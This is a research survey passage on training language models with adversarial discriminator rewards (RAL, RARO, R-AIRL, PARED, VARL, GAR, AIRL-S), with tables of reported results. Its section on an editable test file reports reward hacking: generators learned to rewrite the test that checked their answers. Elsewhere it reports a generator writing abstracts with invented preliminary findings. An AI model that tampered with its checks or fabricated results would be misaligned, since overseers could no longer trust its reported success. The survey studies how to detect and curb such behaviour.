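A discriminator can supply the generator's whole reward, so training needs examples of good answers but no verifier or human comparisons. However, if the discriminator relies on the wrong cue, nothing else corrects the generator. *Fine-tuning Language Models with Generative Adversarial Reward Modelling* (2023) was an early attempt at this with large language models and introduced reinforcement learning with generative adversarial feedback (RLGAF). Its discriminator learned to separate expert demonstrations from the generator's responses. The generator trained on the discriminator's scores and never on the demonstrations. The paper reported results competitive with RLHF and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which it called preliminary.

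Work since 2025 has mostly applied the idea to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Example answers are common, but few include the reasoning, so SFT has little reasoning to train on. When the discriminator rewards only the final answer, the generator can learn its own reasoning, as it can with a verifier's reward.

### What the developer has to supply

Generative adversarial distillation needs a stronger model's replies, but four other methods have different requirements. Bou and colleagues proposed Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) introduced Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO) in *Escaping the Verifier*. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) introduced Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL) in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement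 Learning*. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* presents Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED).

| Method | The developer supplies | The discriminator reads | Positive examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAL | Prompts with reference answers | The prompt and one final answer | Reference answers |
| RARO | Prompts with reference answers | The prompt and two final answers, one from each source | The reference answer in each pair |
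| R-AIRL | Prompts with full expert reasoning | The reasoning and the answer, token by token | Expert responses, and generated ones that reach the expert's answer |
| PARED | Demonstrations for each audience, and a list of features to measure | Eight numbers that describe the response | Demonstrations |

RAL and PARED treat every generated response as a negative example, even a perfect one. Of the four, only R-AIRL can treat a generated response as positive.

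### Recovering a hidden verifier

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks that have a verifier, which they used only for evaluation. A 0.6-billion-parameter generator multiplied two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, a 1.7-billion-parameter generator edited a Python file so that an expression used each of three or four given numbers once and equaled a target. An 8-billion-parameter generator worked out a molecule's formula from its SMILES string, a text notation for chemical structure that leaves most hydrogens implicit. The discriminator gave its verdict without reasoning first.

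The table gives the share of correct answers on 800 held-out problems per task, with 95% intervals.

| Task | SFT | RAL, discriminator the generator's size | RAL, largest discriminator | Verifier as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.005 ± 0.008 | 0.861 ± 0.024 (0.6B) | 0.949 ± 0.016 (4B) | 0.938 ± 0.017 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.449 ± 0.034 | 0.718 ± 0.031 (1.7B) | 0.878 ± 0.023 (32B) | 0.858 ± 0.024 |
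| Chemical formulas | 0.945 ± 0.016 | 0.773 ± 0.029 (8B) | 0.816 ± 0.027 (32B) | 0.679 ± 0.033 |

SFT failed at multiplication because the references contain only the product, so the fine-tuned model had to write up to eight digits without showing any working. The RAL generator could work through the calculation first and was rewarded for the result. On the chemistry task, RAL beat the verifier, but SFT on the same 17,938 examples beat both by a wide margin, so a developer with that dataset would have no reason to use RAL. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may matter less on this task.

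On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the largest discriminators matched the verifier. The intervals overlap, so the data don't support a stronger claim. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the verifier runs to see whether more co-training would close the gap. The table reports each run's best score on the held-out problems.

"Reference answers alone" also needs some qualification, because the prompts give the discriminator information about the task. The multiplication prompt states that a reference is an exact product. The Countdown-Code prompt includes the puzzle's rules and whether the generator changed the test file. References never change that file, so tampering would be an easy cue for the discriminator, which may partly explain why the generator rarely tampered.

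Multiplication problems have one right answer, so they give RAL the same information as a verifier, which also just compares the answer with the reference. The experiment tests whether a discriminator can learn to make that comparison by itself. Training went over the 20,000 problems about 19 times, so a large discriminator could have memorised some of the products without learning to check them. The generator still had to learn to multiply, since it was scored on new problems. But memorised references would help much less on tasks with a great many acceptable answers.

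Countdown-Code partly tests that harder case, because a target usually has several valid expressions. The discriminator's accuracy fell towards chance on multiplication but stayed above chance on Countdown-Code. Bou and colleagues suggest that it was detecting which valid solutions the references tend to use. GPT-5.5 wrote those references, so some of the reward may have been for writing expressions the way GPT-5.5 does. This evidently did little harm, as the share of correct answers kept rising.

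### Abstracts, where no verifier exists

The next experiment used 5,000 biomedical paper abstracts as references. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter model, received the same instruction every time: write a plausible research abstract. The instruction didn't mention medicine, so the generator could learn which field to write about only from the reward given by a 14-billion-parameter discriminator. The share of abstracts that a separate classifier labeled biomedical rose to nearly 100%. Diversity, measured as the average distance between numerical representations of the abstracts' meanings, dipped and then returned to about its starting level.

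For comparison, Bou and colleagues trained the same generator against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku received a generated abstract and a real one and had to pick the real one. The generator earned 1 if Haiku picked wrongly and 0 otherwise. Although Haiku's prompt included the information that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical, the reward rose steadily while diversity fell. At the end, 125 of 128 abstracts described experiments on microplastics in Pacific oysters. Their wording varied, so a check for repeated phrases would have missed the collapse.

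A discriminator updated during training would very probably have learned to treat oysters as a sign of generated text, much as updating the discriminator in generative adversarial distillation stopped excessive length from being rewarded. Haiku was not updated, so it could not learn this, and because it compared one pair at a time, it could not detect the repetition either.

The contrast illustrates the mechanism well but measures it poorly, because the two setups differ in more than whether the discriminator is frozen. Haiku is a different model and was never trained on the references. It compared pairs of abstracts and gave rewards of 0 or 1, whereas the RAL discriminator scored single abstracts and gave probabilities. Using a frozen copy of the 14B discriminator, fitted once to the references, would have isolated the effect of updating.

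The last and largest experiment used abstracts of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. The generator (Qwen3-32B) received only a proposal's title, and the discriminator (Qwen3-235B) judged whether an abstract was real. After training, evaluators saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which they chose wrongly, so 50% means they did no better than guessing. The human evaluators all held or were studying for a biomedical PhD.

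| Writer of the generated abstracts | Human experts fooled | Five language models fooled, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44% | At most 4% |
| Qwen3-32B after SFT | Not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 55% | 35% |

The result with human experts is weaker than it looks. The 55% has an interval of ±9 points, so chance could explain some of the 11-point gain over the untrained model. The untrained model also fooled more experts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which suggests that the test measures resemblance to a typical abstract much more than the quality of the science. The language-model evaluators are harder to fool, and the rise from almost nothing to 35% is unlikely to be noise.

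In one published example, the generator had only a title, about a nanomedicine for acute kidney injury. Its abstract reported invented preliminary studies in which the treatment outperformed an existing drug candidate in mice. The discriminator's reward favours such claims because real abstracts often cite preliminary findings, and it can't penalise false ones because neither the title nor the text shows whether a finding is genuine. All five language models and most of the human experts took this abstract for the real one. Bou and colleagues name the missing results as a limitation and propose giving real results to both the generator and the discriminator.

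### A curriculum or a cycle

In the experiments with abstracts, the generator's reward and the discriminator's accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern. The reward rose when the generator found a feature that the discriminator associated with real text. The discriminator then learned to recognise the new abstracts, so its accuracy recovered and the reward fell until the generator found another such feature.

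Bou and colleagues interpret this as a curriculum that moves from easy features to deeper ones. The curves alone can't establish that, because the players in the two-number game also take turns gaining an advantage, and neither makes lasting progress. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the generator ever returns to its earlier behavior and whether anything outside the adversarial game improves.

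The grant experiment favours a curriculum over a cycle on both counts. The discriminator kept training on stored earlier abstracts, and its accuracy on them stayed high while its accuracy on current ones rose and fell, so the generator would not have gained by returning to an old trick. The generator also kept using features after they had stopped fooling the discriminator. When a feature is equally common in the references and the generated text, the discriminator neither rewards nor penalises it, so the generator can keep it. In a cycle, the generator would have had to drop it. The fooling rate against the five outside models, which took no part in training, passed every baseline within 500 steps and later reached 35%.

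Bou and colleagues list fluctuations in the fooling rate as a limitation and write that the run repeatedly recovered from drops. A developer who stops such a run at a fixed step might stop it during a drop. The rate fluctuated even though this was the only one of the five experiments to use stored examples and a slowly averaged copy of the discriminator for scoring.

### One model in both roles

RARO uses the same weights for the generator and the discriminator, which Cai and colleagues call a critic. Their starting point is that SFT has no exact form when the expert's reasoning is missing. The probability of an expert answer $a$ to a question $q$ is a sum over every chain of reasoning $z$ that could lead to it:

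$$\pi_\theta(a\mid q) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(a,z\mid q)$$

The sum has far too many terms to compute. Cai and colleagues therefore look for a reward $r_\phi$ whose best KL-regularised policy, $\pi^*_\phi$, makes the expert answers probable. With the closed form $\pi^*_\phi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, the gradient of the expert answers' log-probability is

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathrm{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^*_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a',q)\big]\Big)$$

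Like a discriminator update, this update raises the scores of expert answers and lowers those of the policy's own answers. In practice the current generator is used in place of $\pi^*_\phi$, so the argument is exact only if the generator keeps up with each change in the reward.

Let $r_\phi$ be the probability $p$ that the discriminator labels an answer "expert". Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the first term is a policy gradient that gives the discriminator a reward of 1 for labeling an expert answer "expert". Since $-\nabla p = \nabla(1-p)$, the second term gives it a reward of 1 for labeling a generated answer "policy". The discriminator can thus be trained by reinforcement learning, like the generator, and can reason at length before it gives a verdict.

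RARO's final version compares two answers, one from each source, and allows a third verdict, a tie:

| Verdict | Discriminator's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Mistakes the generator's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |

In the two mathematics tasks, a tie gives the discriminator a reward of 0.55 and the generator a reward of 0.6. A discriminator that picks a side and is right with probability $p$ gets $p$ on average, so it does better to declare a tie whenever $p$ is below 0.55. Allowing ties helps once the generator's answers are good, because a discriminator forced to guess between two equally good answers would give the generator 0 or 1 at random.

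Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown with the target fixed at 24, on mathematics problems from DeepMath, and on poetry, with poems from the Poetry Foundation as references. GPT-5 compared each generated poem with the human one. The table gives percentages, and the standard deviations for RARO are 1.5 to 2.6 points.

| Task and generator size | Before training | Best baseline without a verifier | RARO | Verifier as reward |
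|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B, wins against human poems | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | None exists |

On Countdown, the trained generator tried combinations one after another, noted whether each was too high or too low, and stopped when one worked. Its accuracy rose with the reasoning limit, from 33.1% at 256 tokens to 61.3% at 4,096, while the SFT model's stayed at 40.7% at every limit. The discriminator received only final answers, so the generator developed this search strategy without any example of it.

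The gap between RARO and training with a verifier is small on Countdown and between 7 and 10 points on DeepMath. Checking a Countdown answer takes a few sums, but checking a DeepMath answer can mean solving the problem again, and RARO's discriminator is no better at mathematics than its generator. In the 1.5B experiments, the discriminator also declared a tie about 70% of the time, although the generator ended up with only 41% of its answers right. Many of those ties must have gone to wrong answers, which then received the same reward as right ones.

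Training was less stable on poetry. The rewards of both the generator and the discriminator oscillated, as did the score on validation prompts, though this score rose overall. Cai and colleagues compare this with image GANs, where a strong discriminator can overfit to temporary quirks of the generator. They also suggest that some of the oscillation may reflect real ambiguity, as the generator moves between equally good poetic styles. Even the best model won only a quarter of its comparisons with the references.

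Sharing the weights keeps compute down. A RARO step took 15% longer than a verifier step on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO also needs more steps.

### Labels from the expert's answer

R-AIRL trains on the expert's full reasoning, and its discriminator scores the response token by token. Fanconi and colleagues argue that labelling all expert text positive and all generated text negative trains a discriminator to recognise style. They instead label a generated response positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's and negative otherwise. They also create negatives by corrupting expert reasoning, for example by changing a number or flipping a plus to a minus. Both classes then contain text in the generator's style and in the expert's, so style is much less useful for telling them apart.

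Their ablation is the most direct evidence on the value of authorship labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter generator reached 31% accuracy with labels based on authorship and 56% with labels based on answer agreement. The correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18 with authorship labels and 0.47 with agreement labels, and adding the corrupted examples raised it to 0.54.

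The main results below are for the version that takes its reward from the discriminator's score on the last token. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MedReason covers medical exam questions. The figures are accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals of about ±2 points.

| Benchmark | Generator | SFT | R-AIRL | Verifier as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
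| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat SFT by at least about 14 points on GSM8K. Elsewhere the difference was small, from −3.9 to +1.7 points. Training with the verifier scored highest in every comparison, as expected, because on these benchmarks checking whether the final answer agrees with the expert's is itself a verifier. Fanconi and colleagues call R-AIRL verifier-free, and it does avoid a separately built checker. But its discriminator learns from the verifier's signal and passes a noisier version of it to the generator, so R-AIRL is only a loose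 test of what a discriminator can do alone.

Unlike a verifier's reward, the learned reward can also help select responses and locate errors. When Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 responses and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 settings. They also planted single errors in correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. With Llama-3.1-8B, the sharpest drop was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance.

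Scoring every token gives more detailed feedback but makes training much less stable. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% when rewarded at the last token, but only 38.4% when rewarded at every token. In some of the runs that rewarded every token, the reward rose or the discriminator's accuracy fell without a lasting gain in correct answers. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to errors in the discriminator's scores for individual tokens, which accumulate into a noisy reward.

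### A small discriminator over named features

RAL uses large discriminators, whereas PARED's discriminator is a logistic regression with 45 adjustable weights. PARED represents each response as eight numbers, and the regression's inputs are those numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The demonstrations were 4,000 replies that GPT-5.1 wrote for either adults or children. Each audience has its own discriminator, and a single generator learns to write for whichever audience the prompt names.

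The table shows how often each trained model beat the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash and excluding ties. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. Here the preferred responses came from GPT-5.1.

| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | n/a |
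| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of two feature scores as reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did worse than plain SFT when training started from the original model, but running it after SFT added nearly 7 points to SFT's win rate. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED beat SFT even from the original model, with a win rate of 64.6% against 57.9%. Starting it after SFT gave almost the same result, 65.5%. On Gemma 3-4B, a model from another family, SFT alone reached 50.1% and PARED after SFT reached 61.8%.

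Two of the eight features are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter model, so the reward doesn't come from demonstrations alone. The table's third row uses the average of these two scores as the reward, with no discriminator. Starting from the original model, this matched PARED. Starting from the SFT model, it lost some of SFT's gains, while PARED kept them, which suggests that the discriminator helps after SFT has made the easier improvements. The discriminator learns how helpful, cautious and long the demonstrations are, whereas the average only rewards higher scores.

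### When the game gets past surface cues

Adversarial training progressed furthest on tasks whose answers left little room for style. The answer to a multiplication problem has no tone or formatting, so once the generator writes numbers of the right length, they differ from the references only in whether they are correct. Abstracts and poems give a discriminator many more ways to tell generated text from the references, and both tasks produced oscillating runs.

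With long responses, the choice of labels or inputs can partly make up for this. Answer agreement nearly doubled R-AIRL's accuracy in the ablation. RAL hides the reasoning from its discriminator and RARO compares only final answers, which removes the part of a response where a generator's style is easiest to spot.

A run can also stall because the discriminator declares a tie on every pair. This happened when Cai and colleagues stopped RARO's discriminator from reasoning before its verdict. If the discriminator can't pick the expert answer more than 55% of the time, its best strategy is to always declare a tie, and the generator then receives a reward of 0.6 for everything and learns nothing. Accuracy on DeepMath was 35.9%, against 41.3% for the full method. Without stored past answers, the discriminator's reward began to swing after about 300 steps, and the run ended in the same constant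 tie with an accuracy of 35.4%. Accuracy fell less without the tie option (to 38.6%) and with separate models for the two roles (to 39.4%). Chance could explain these drops of 2.7 and 1.9 points, since the standard deviation is 1.9 points.

Discriminator size matters most where checking an answer is hard. In RAL's Countdown-Code runs, only the 14B and 32B discriminators brought a 1.7B generator close to the verifier's result, and the 32B one is nearly 19 times the generator's size. Smaller discriminators were enough for multiplication, where the 1.7B and 4B ones closed the gap within 3,000 steps. On the chemistry task, even a discriminator of the generator's own size gave better results than training with the verifier. The developer can discard the discriminator after training, but during training it may well use more compute than any other part of the run.

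RARO's results hint that reasoning can partly make up for a smaller discriminator. With a discriminator the same size as its generator, RARO came within about 3 points of the verifier on Countdown. RAL's same-size discriminator, which answers in one token, was 14 points behind on its own version of the puzzle. The tasks, model families and training recipes differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Neither team tried a large discriminator that also reasons.

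All three reasoning methods still rely on an outside measure to choose a checkpoint or a result to report. Cai and colleagues and Fanconi and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, and Bou and colleagues reported the best held-out accuracy for the three tasks with verifiers. For mathematics, that score came from a verifier. A developer without a verifier would have to choose the checkpoint some other way. The discriminator's reward is a poor guide because it can rise while accuracy doesn't.

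## Combining a discriminator with a verifier or a second reward model

A verifier checks whether a response works, but not how the generator reached it. A discriminator compares responses with the references and often detects an odd manner sooner than a wrong result. Several methods therefore train the generator on both signals. The verifier, or a reward model standing in for one, defines success, and the discriminator keeps successful responses close to the references. How the developer combines the two rewards determines how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other.

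### Pass rate times resemblance

Damani and colleagues call their method VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). Because it multiplies the verifier's result by the discriminator's score, the average reward splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y \text{ passes}\}\,D(x,y)\big] = \Pr(y \text{ passes})\cdot \mathbb{E}\big[D(x,y)\mid y \text{ passes}\big]$$

In the earlier example of four patches, two pass, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Their mean score of 0.4 times the pass rate of 0.5 gives 0.2, the average of the four rewards. Damani and colleagues instead use the mean score over all responses, which is 0.425 here and gives a product of 0.21, so their version holds only if passing and failing responses have the same average score. The slip doesn't affect training, because the discriminator learns only from passing responses. With the best discriminator, the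 mean score of the passing responses rises as the Vincze-Le Cam divergence between them and the references falls.

Damani and colleagues argue that multiplying the two rewards puts correctness first. This holds for single responses, because any passing response earns more than any failing one, but the generator can still raise its average reward by passing less often. Suppose full rewrites pass 90% of the time and score 0.2, while small edits pass 50% of the time and score 0.5. The rewrites earn 0.18 on average and the small edits 0.25, so training favours the small edits.

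### Bug fixes and stories

The bug-fixing task used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with unit tests and a human-written fix. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reasoned before writing a patch. The discriminator started as a copy of the same model and read the problem, the faulty program and the patch, but not the reasoning.

VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%, about the same gain as training on the tests alone. But the generator trained only on tests learned to replace whole programs, although the prompt asked for corrections, not rewrites. Damani and colleagues counted the tokens that each patch inserted or deleted, and VARL's counts were close to those for human patches. Supervised fine-tuning also kept the edits small but did little to improve accuracy.

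In one published example, the faulty program used `^`, which is bitwise XOR in Python, to compute powers. It also stored the result of a `.sort()` call, which returns `None`. The fine-tuned model corrected the powers but not the sorting error. The test-trained model replaced the program with a new function that gave wrong answers. VARL's patch corrected both errors and kept the rest of the logic.

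For story writing, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite compared generated stories with human ones during training, and a win counted as a pass. Damani and colleagues evaluated with GPT-5.5 and a different prompt, so that a generator could not do well just by fitting the training judge. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, but training on the judge alone did slightly better.

The judge-trained stories were much more alike, however. GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories from each method on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. More than half of the judge-trained stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones, and around 30% were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other methods' stories. VARL's mix of features stayed much closer to the human mix. This is partly a result of the design, because the discriminator read summaries that already covered tone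 and descriptive richness, two of the 15 features. The labels show that VARL matched what the discriminator could see, but they are weaker evidence about anything the summaries left out.

### A test file that the generator can edit

The third task was a version of Countdown-Code in which the generator could cheat by rewriting the test that checks its answer. The generator returns one file with its arithmetic expression and another with the test, which it is instructed to leave unchanged. The training reward comes from running the returned expression against the returned test, so a rewritten test can pass any answer. Damani and colleagues measured real success by running the same expression against the original test. The hacking rate is the gap between the training reward and real success.

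All runs started from a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations by o4-mini. The generator trained only on the hackable reward soon stopped solving the arithmetic problems and edited the test instead. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to that of a run trained on the original test. In one published answer, the VARL generator had to make 56 from 2, 29 and 54, and found $(54/2)+29$ on its twelfth attempt.

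Under VARL, the hacking rate rose around step 30 and then fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that tampering became common enough for the discriminator to recognise it as a sign of generated text, after which tampered answers received almost no reward. The same process curbed runaway reply length in generative adversarial distillation.

With the discriminator as the only reward, the generator showed little reward hacking but also little improvement. Bou and colleagues reached 72% to 88% on their version of the task with a discriminator alone, so the lack of improvement here may be due to the recipe or the length of the run. At 128 prompts per update, one pass over 15,000 prompts is only about 117 updates.

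### Why a KL penalty did not stop the hacking

The usual way to keep a generator close to good behaviour is to fine-tune it on demonstrations and then add a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. When Damani and colleagues tried this with penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, the hacking rate stayed above 96% at every weight, compared with 1% for VARL.

Their explanation is that the penalty works on tokens, while tampering is a property of the whole answer. A tampered test file shares most of its text with an honest one, so it can stay probable under the fine-tuned model. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the fine-tuned model tampers in 1% of its answers. A generator that always tampers but is otherwise unchanged then has a KL divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from the fine-tuned model. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while tampering raises the pass rate from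 20% to 100%, a gain of 0.8. The weight would have to be about 17 times larger to cancel that gain.

The experiment therefore rules out weak penalties but did not test strong ones. A strong penalty, however, also discourages the generator from learning to solve the problems. In story writing, the largest penalty weight held back the win rate, and the stories were still less like human ones than VARL's.

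GANPO also applies a discriminator where developers would normally rely on a KL penalty. It supplements a preference loss with discriminators that take hidden representations as input, the lists of numbers a network computes before it chooses each token. These numbers change smoothly with the weights, so the discriminator term needs no policy gradient. But a developer can't inspect hidden representations as easily as the size of a patch or the summary of a story.

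### Multiplying or adding the two rewards

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the verifier's result to the discriminator's score. This made little difference in bug fixing, because small edits tend to score well with the discriminator and the tests are hard to fool, but it made a large difference on Countdown-Code.

For example, suppose the discriminator has learned to recognise tampering and gives it 0.02, while an honest attempt scores 0.5 and succeeds 20% of the time. With multiplication, tampering gets a reward of 0.02 and an honest attempt averages $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, so honest attempts are favoured. With addition, tampering gets 1.02, because the discriminator's low score does not reduce the verifier's reward of 1, while an honest attempt averages $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$. Honest attempts would have to succeed more than 52% of the time to get a higher average reward than tampering,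 and a generator that has stopped attempting the problems will not reach that rate.

Multiplication also has a weakness when successes are rare. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of passing, a group of eight has a 66% chance of containing no passing answer, in which case only an added discriminator score could still rank the answers. A developer with a hackable verifier has good reason to multiply, but one with a reliable verifier and hard problems may do better by adding.

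### A coherence reward that favours two chords

Wu and colleagues added the rewards together. Their chord generator, a small eight-layer Transformer, chooses chords without access to the melody's next note. Its main reward came from frozen models that had learned which chords go with which melodies. A generator can exploit this coherence reward by repeating a few safe chords, which fit almost any melody but soon bore the person playing. One musician complained of an earlier system, ReaLchords, that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

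The full reward gives equal weight to the coherence reward, a set of rule-based penalties for faults such as silence or long repetition, and the adversarial term $-\log(1-D)$, whose discriminator is updated during the run. The discriminator receives only the chords, so it can learn what real chord sequences look like but not whether they fit the melody, which the coherence reward measures. When Wu and colleagues also gave the discriminator the melody, both harmony and diversity fell, and they suspect that it had memorised melody-chord pairs from the training songs.

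The table compares training runs that differ only in whether they use the discriminator. Harmony is the share of moments when the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi Score, roughly the number of distinct chord sequences in a set.

| Training | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen collection | Diversity, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
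| Coherence reward and rules | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Coherence reward, rules and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The songs' own chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator brought diversity back to roughly the level of real songs. Over three training runs with different random seeds, diversity on the test songs averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1. Harmony improved by 0.020 against a standard deviation of 0.017, so the gain may be due to chance. More diversity isn't always better. On the unseen collection, the supervised model's chords were more varied than those of the songs themselves, and they fitted the melodies worst.

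The runs in both reinforcement-learning rows used a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output, but neither stopped the collapse. The discriminator also restored diversity when Wu and colleagues replaced PPO with a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. Diversity on the test songs was 16.9 without the discriminator and 26.6 with it.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. On average, they rated the version with the discriminator highest on all three questions, and its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. But the ReaLchords model had trained on one dataset instead of three and without the bonus for variety, so the ratings, unlike the table, can't isolate the discriminator's effect.

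Increasing the discriminator's weight didn't help. Doubling it lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and left diversity about the same.

### Scoring reasoning steps beside the final answer

A verifier for mathematics usually checks only the final answer, so a long solution with one slip near the end earns the same zero as nonsense. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, let a discriminator fill in the detail. Their method, GAR, cuts the generator's reasoning into slices of about 320 tokens, and the discriminator gives each slice a yes or a no for sound logic. The generator's reward is

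$$R = R^m + R^s$$

where $R^m$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $R^s$ is the share of slices that got a yes. A wrong answer with eight sound slices out of ten earns 0.8, and a correct answer with three out of ten earns 1.3.

The discriminator has two training rewards of its own. The GAN objective rewards it for telling the generator's slices from reference slices. The second reward, at half the weight, is for verdicts on the slices that agree with whether the final answer was correct. The two can conflict when the generator writes a sound slice on the way to a correct answer, because the agreement reward favours a yes while the GAN objective favours a no. Neither authorship nor the correctness of the final answer is exactly the label the developer wants, since a sound step can also occur in a solution that later goes wrong.

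Liu and colleagues report that GAR raises the share of correct answers on AIME 2024, a competition exam, by 7.3 percentage points, but the baseline is the model before any further training. Their ablation shows where the gain comes from. The generator has 7 billion parameters and the discriminator has 1.5 billion.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Final answer only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
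| Final answer and an ordinary fixed critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Final answer and a fixed slice discriminator | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Final answer and an updated slice discriminator | 61.3 | 44.3 |

On AIME 2024, ordinary reinforcement learning adds 2.3 points, the fixed discriminator adds another 2.3, and updating the discriminator adds a further 2.7. The last step isolates the effect of joint training unusually well, because the fixed and updated discriminators start from the same fine-tuned model. However, the gain is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. The scores average three training runs with ten samples each, but Liu and colleagues don't report the spread between runs. Updating the discriminator with the authorship reward alone gave a score of 60.2, and updating it with the agreement reward alone gave 59.4.

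The method depends on slices of the right length. With slices of 320 to 560 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed near 61%. It fell to 57.4% at 160 tokens and to 56.5% at 1,120 tokens, about the level of training on final answers alone. Liu and colleagues explain that a short slice often contains no error and a long one nearly always contains some, so in both cases the verdicts hardly vary. Training took only 19 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary reinforcement learning, because they made the discriminator give its verdict early and cut its explanation off at 128 tokens. Without the cutoff, training took 43 hours and gave no better result.

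Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, also scored single steps, but their references came from the generator itself. They stored its own solutions that reached the right answer and trained a discriminator to tell the steps of these solutions from the steps of new ones. For a step $c$ after earlier reasoning $s$, the discriminator and its reward are

$$D(c\mid s) = \frac{e^{f(s,c)}}{e^{f(s,c)}+\pi(c\mid s)}, \qquad r = \log\frac{D}{1-D} = f(s,c) - \log\pi(c\mid s)$$

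where $f$ is a learned score. The best $f$ is the logarithm of the step's probability among the references. If the references are simply the current generator's correct solutions, Bayes' rule turns the reward into

$$r = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid s,c)}{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid s)}$$

so each step earns a reward according to how much it changes the chance of success. If the generator succeeds half the time from some point, a step that raises the chance to 80% earns 0.47 and a step that lowers it to 20% earns −0.92. Over a whole correct solution, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to $-\log\Pr(\text{correct})$ for that question, the same total for every correct solution. In this ideal case the discriminator adds no information beyond the verifier's. It shares out the verifier's reward among the steps, which can still make learning easier. The real store also holds older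 solutions, so the formula is only approximate.

Jin and colleagues combined the two training objectives, weighting the step rewards by $\lambda$ and the outcome by $1-\lambda$. They tested the weight on two sets of mathematics problems and one of Python problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Weight on step rewards | AMC | MATH500 | MBPP (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 54.2 | 76.6 | 81.6 |
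| 0.25 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| 0.75 | 59.0 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| 1 (steps only) | 57.8 | 79.4 | 80.7 |

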